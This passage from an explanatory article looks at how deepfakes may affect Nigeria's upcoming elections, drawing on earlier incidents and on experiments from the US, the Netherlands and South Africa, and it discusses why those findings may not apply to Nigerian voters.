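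The authenticity of some recordings stays in dispute, so voters can't tell whether a denial is a lie. In 2023, Obi's party said a leaked recording of a phone call between him and a bishop was a deepfake, but the news site that published it stood by it. BusinessDay's *How AI, deepfakes are deployed to shape political outcomes* reports that the audio had more than 10 million views.

### How small effects can still do harm

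Leichtman's first claim has Nigerian support. SBM's 2026 report on AI and the election says that researchers have found little evidence of AI content alone changing how people vote, according to TechCabal. But a small average effect can still decide a close race. If a fake persuades people to switch from one leading candidate to the other, then:

change in the margin = 2 × voters reached × share of them who switch

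In a hypothetical state assembly race with 20,000 voters, a fake reaches 30 per cent of them, or 6,000 people, and 2 per cent of those switch candidates. These 120 people change the margin by 240 votes, because one candidate loses 120 and the other gains them. If they stay at home instead, the margin changes by 120. An experiment with a few hundred participants would probably miss an effect of 2 per cent. An effect that small would not matter in most races, but Nigerians are filling many assembly seats on the same day, and some of those contests may be close.

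Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that a deepfake's success depends on appearing at the right moment and capturing people's attention. If reputations recover within about a week, as they mostly did in the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, the November picture of Obi in hospital will have little effect on the vote on 16 January. A similar picture released on 14 January would still be fresh in voters' minds. According to Techpoint Africa's *AI could disrupt Nigeria's 2027 election*, fact-checkers exposed the fake recording of Atiku in 2023 only after it had spread widely.

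Where tensions are high, a fake's average effect on viewers can be the wrong thing to measure. If a fake provoked one viewer in 1,000 to violence and left the rest unmoved, no survey would detect the effect, but 100 people would be provoked if 100,000 saw it. This is why the fake report of soldiers guarding cattle near Yelwata, which Dubawa called the clearest warning yet of what the election faced, was dangerous. Falsely claiming that something real is fake can be dangerous too. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

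### What may differ in Nigeria

None of these experiments tested Nigerian voters. CIVICUS concluded that research on deepfakes focuses on rich Western countries, and the South African study is a rare exception. But its participants were not typical of African voters. They joined through an online survey platform, were 31 years old on average, and rated their own digital skills at 4.4 out of 5.

The similar results in the United States and the Netherlands suggest that some reactions don't depend on a country's party system. Nigerians probably resent a faked insult much as Americans do. Other findings are less likely to apply in Nigeria.

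Americans could compare the fake Pelosi with years of real speeches, and most noticed that it sounded wrong. Voters who have never heard their assembly candidate speak can't make that comparison, so a fake of that candidate might be more convincing than any in these studies. It might also do more harm, since those voters have no existing opinion of the candidate.

Fakes also reach voters differently on WhatsApp than in an experiment, where a stranger shows the participant a clip once. A cousin or a pastor may forward the clip several times to a group where no fact-check ever appears. Petrova reports that repetition increased the damage to Pelosi among the American participants. Nigerians also place high trust in pictures and voice recordings, according to Victoria Oladipo, the founder of the group Learn Politics, in Forus' *When democracy gets deepfaked*, though this is an informed opinion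 rather than a measurement.

People's reasons for sharing also vary between African countries. CIVICUS describes a study of six of them which found that sharing political information could be an act of courage in Zimbabwe, while South Africans felt less urge to share political news. Even the South African results may therefore not apply to Nigeria.

Many Nigerians also doubt that their votes will count. Most of the experiments measured opinions of politicians, but where people distrust the count, a fake could do more damage by persuading them that officials have already fixed the result than by changing their opinion of a candidate. Some might stay at home, and others might reject an honest result. Experiments with fakes of Warren or Pelosi can't show how likely either reaction is.

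Party loyalty explains much of the American evidence, including why voters forgive their own side, but it too may work differently in Nigeria. Obi has changed parties since the last election, and many of his supporters probably followed him rather than the party. The results among Black South Africans suggest that ethnicity or religion might take the place of party for some voters, but nobody has tested this with Nigerian deepfakes.

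Nigerian researchers could run such a test fairly cheaply, but using current candidates would be unsafe because the fakes might influence real votes or leak onto WhatsApp. Schiff and colleagues used politicians who were no longer active for a similar reason. Invented assembly candidates would work even better, because most voters know almost as little about the real ones.
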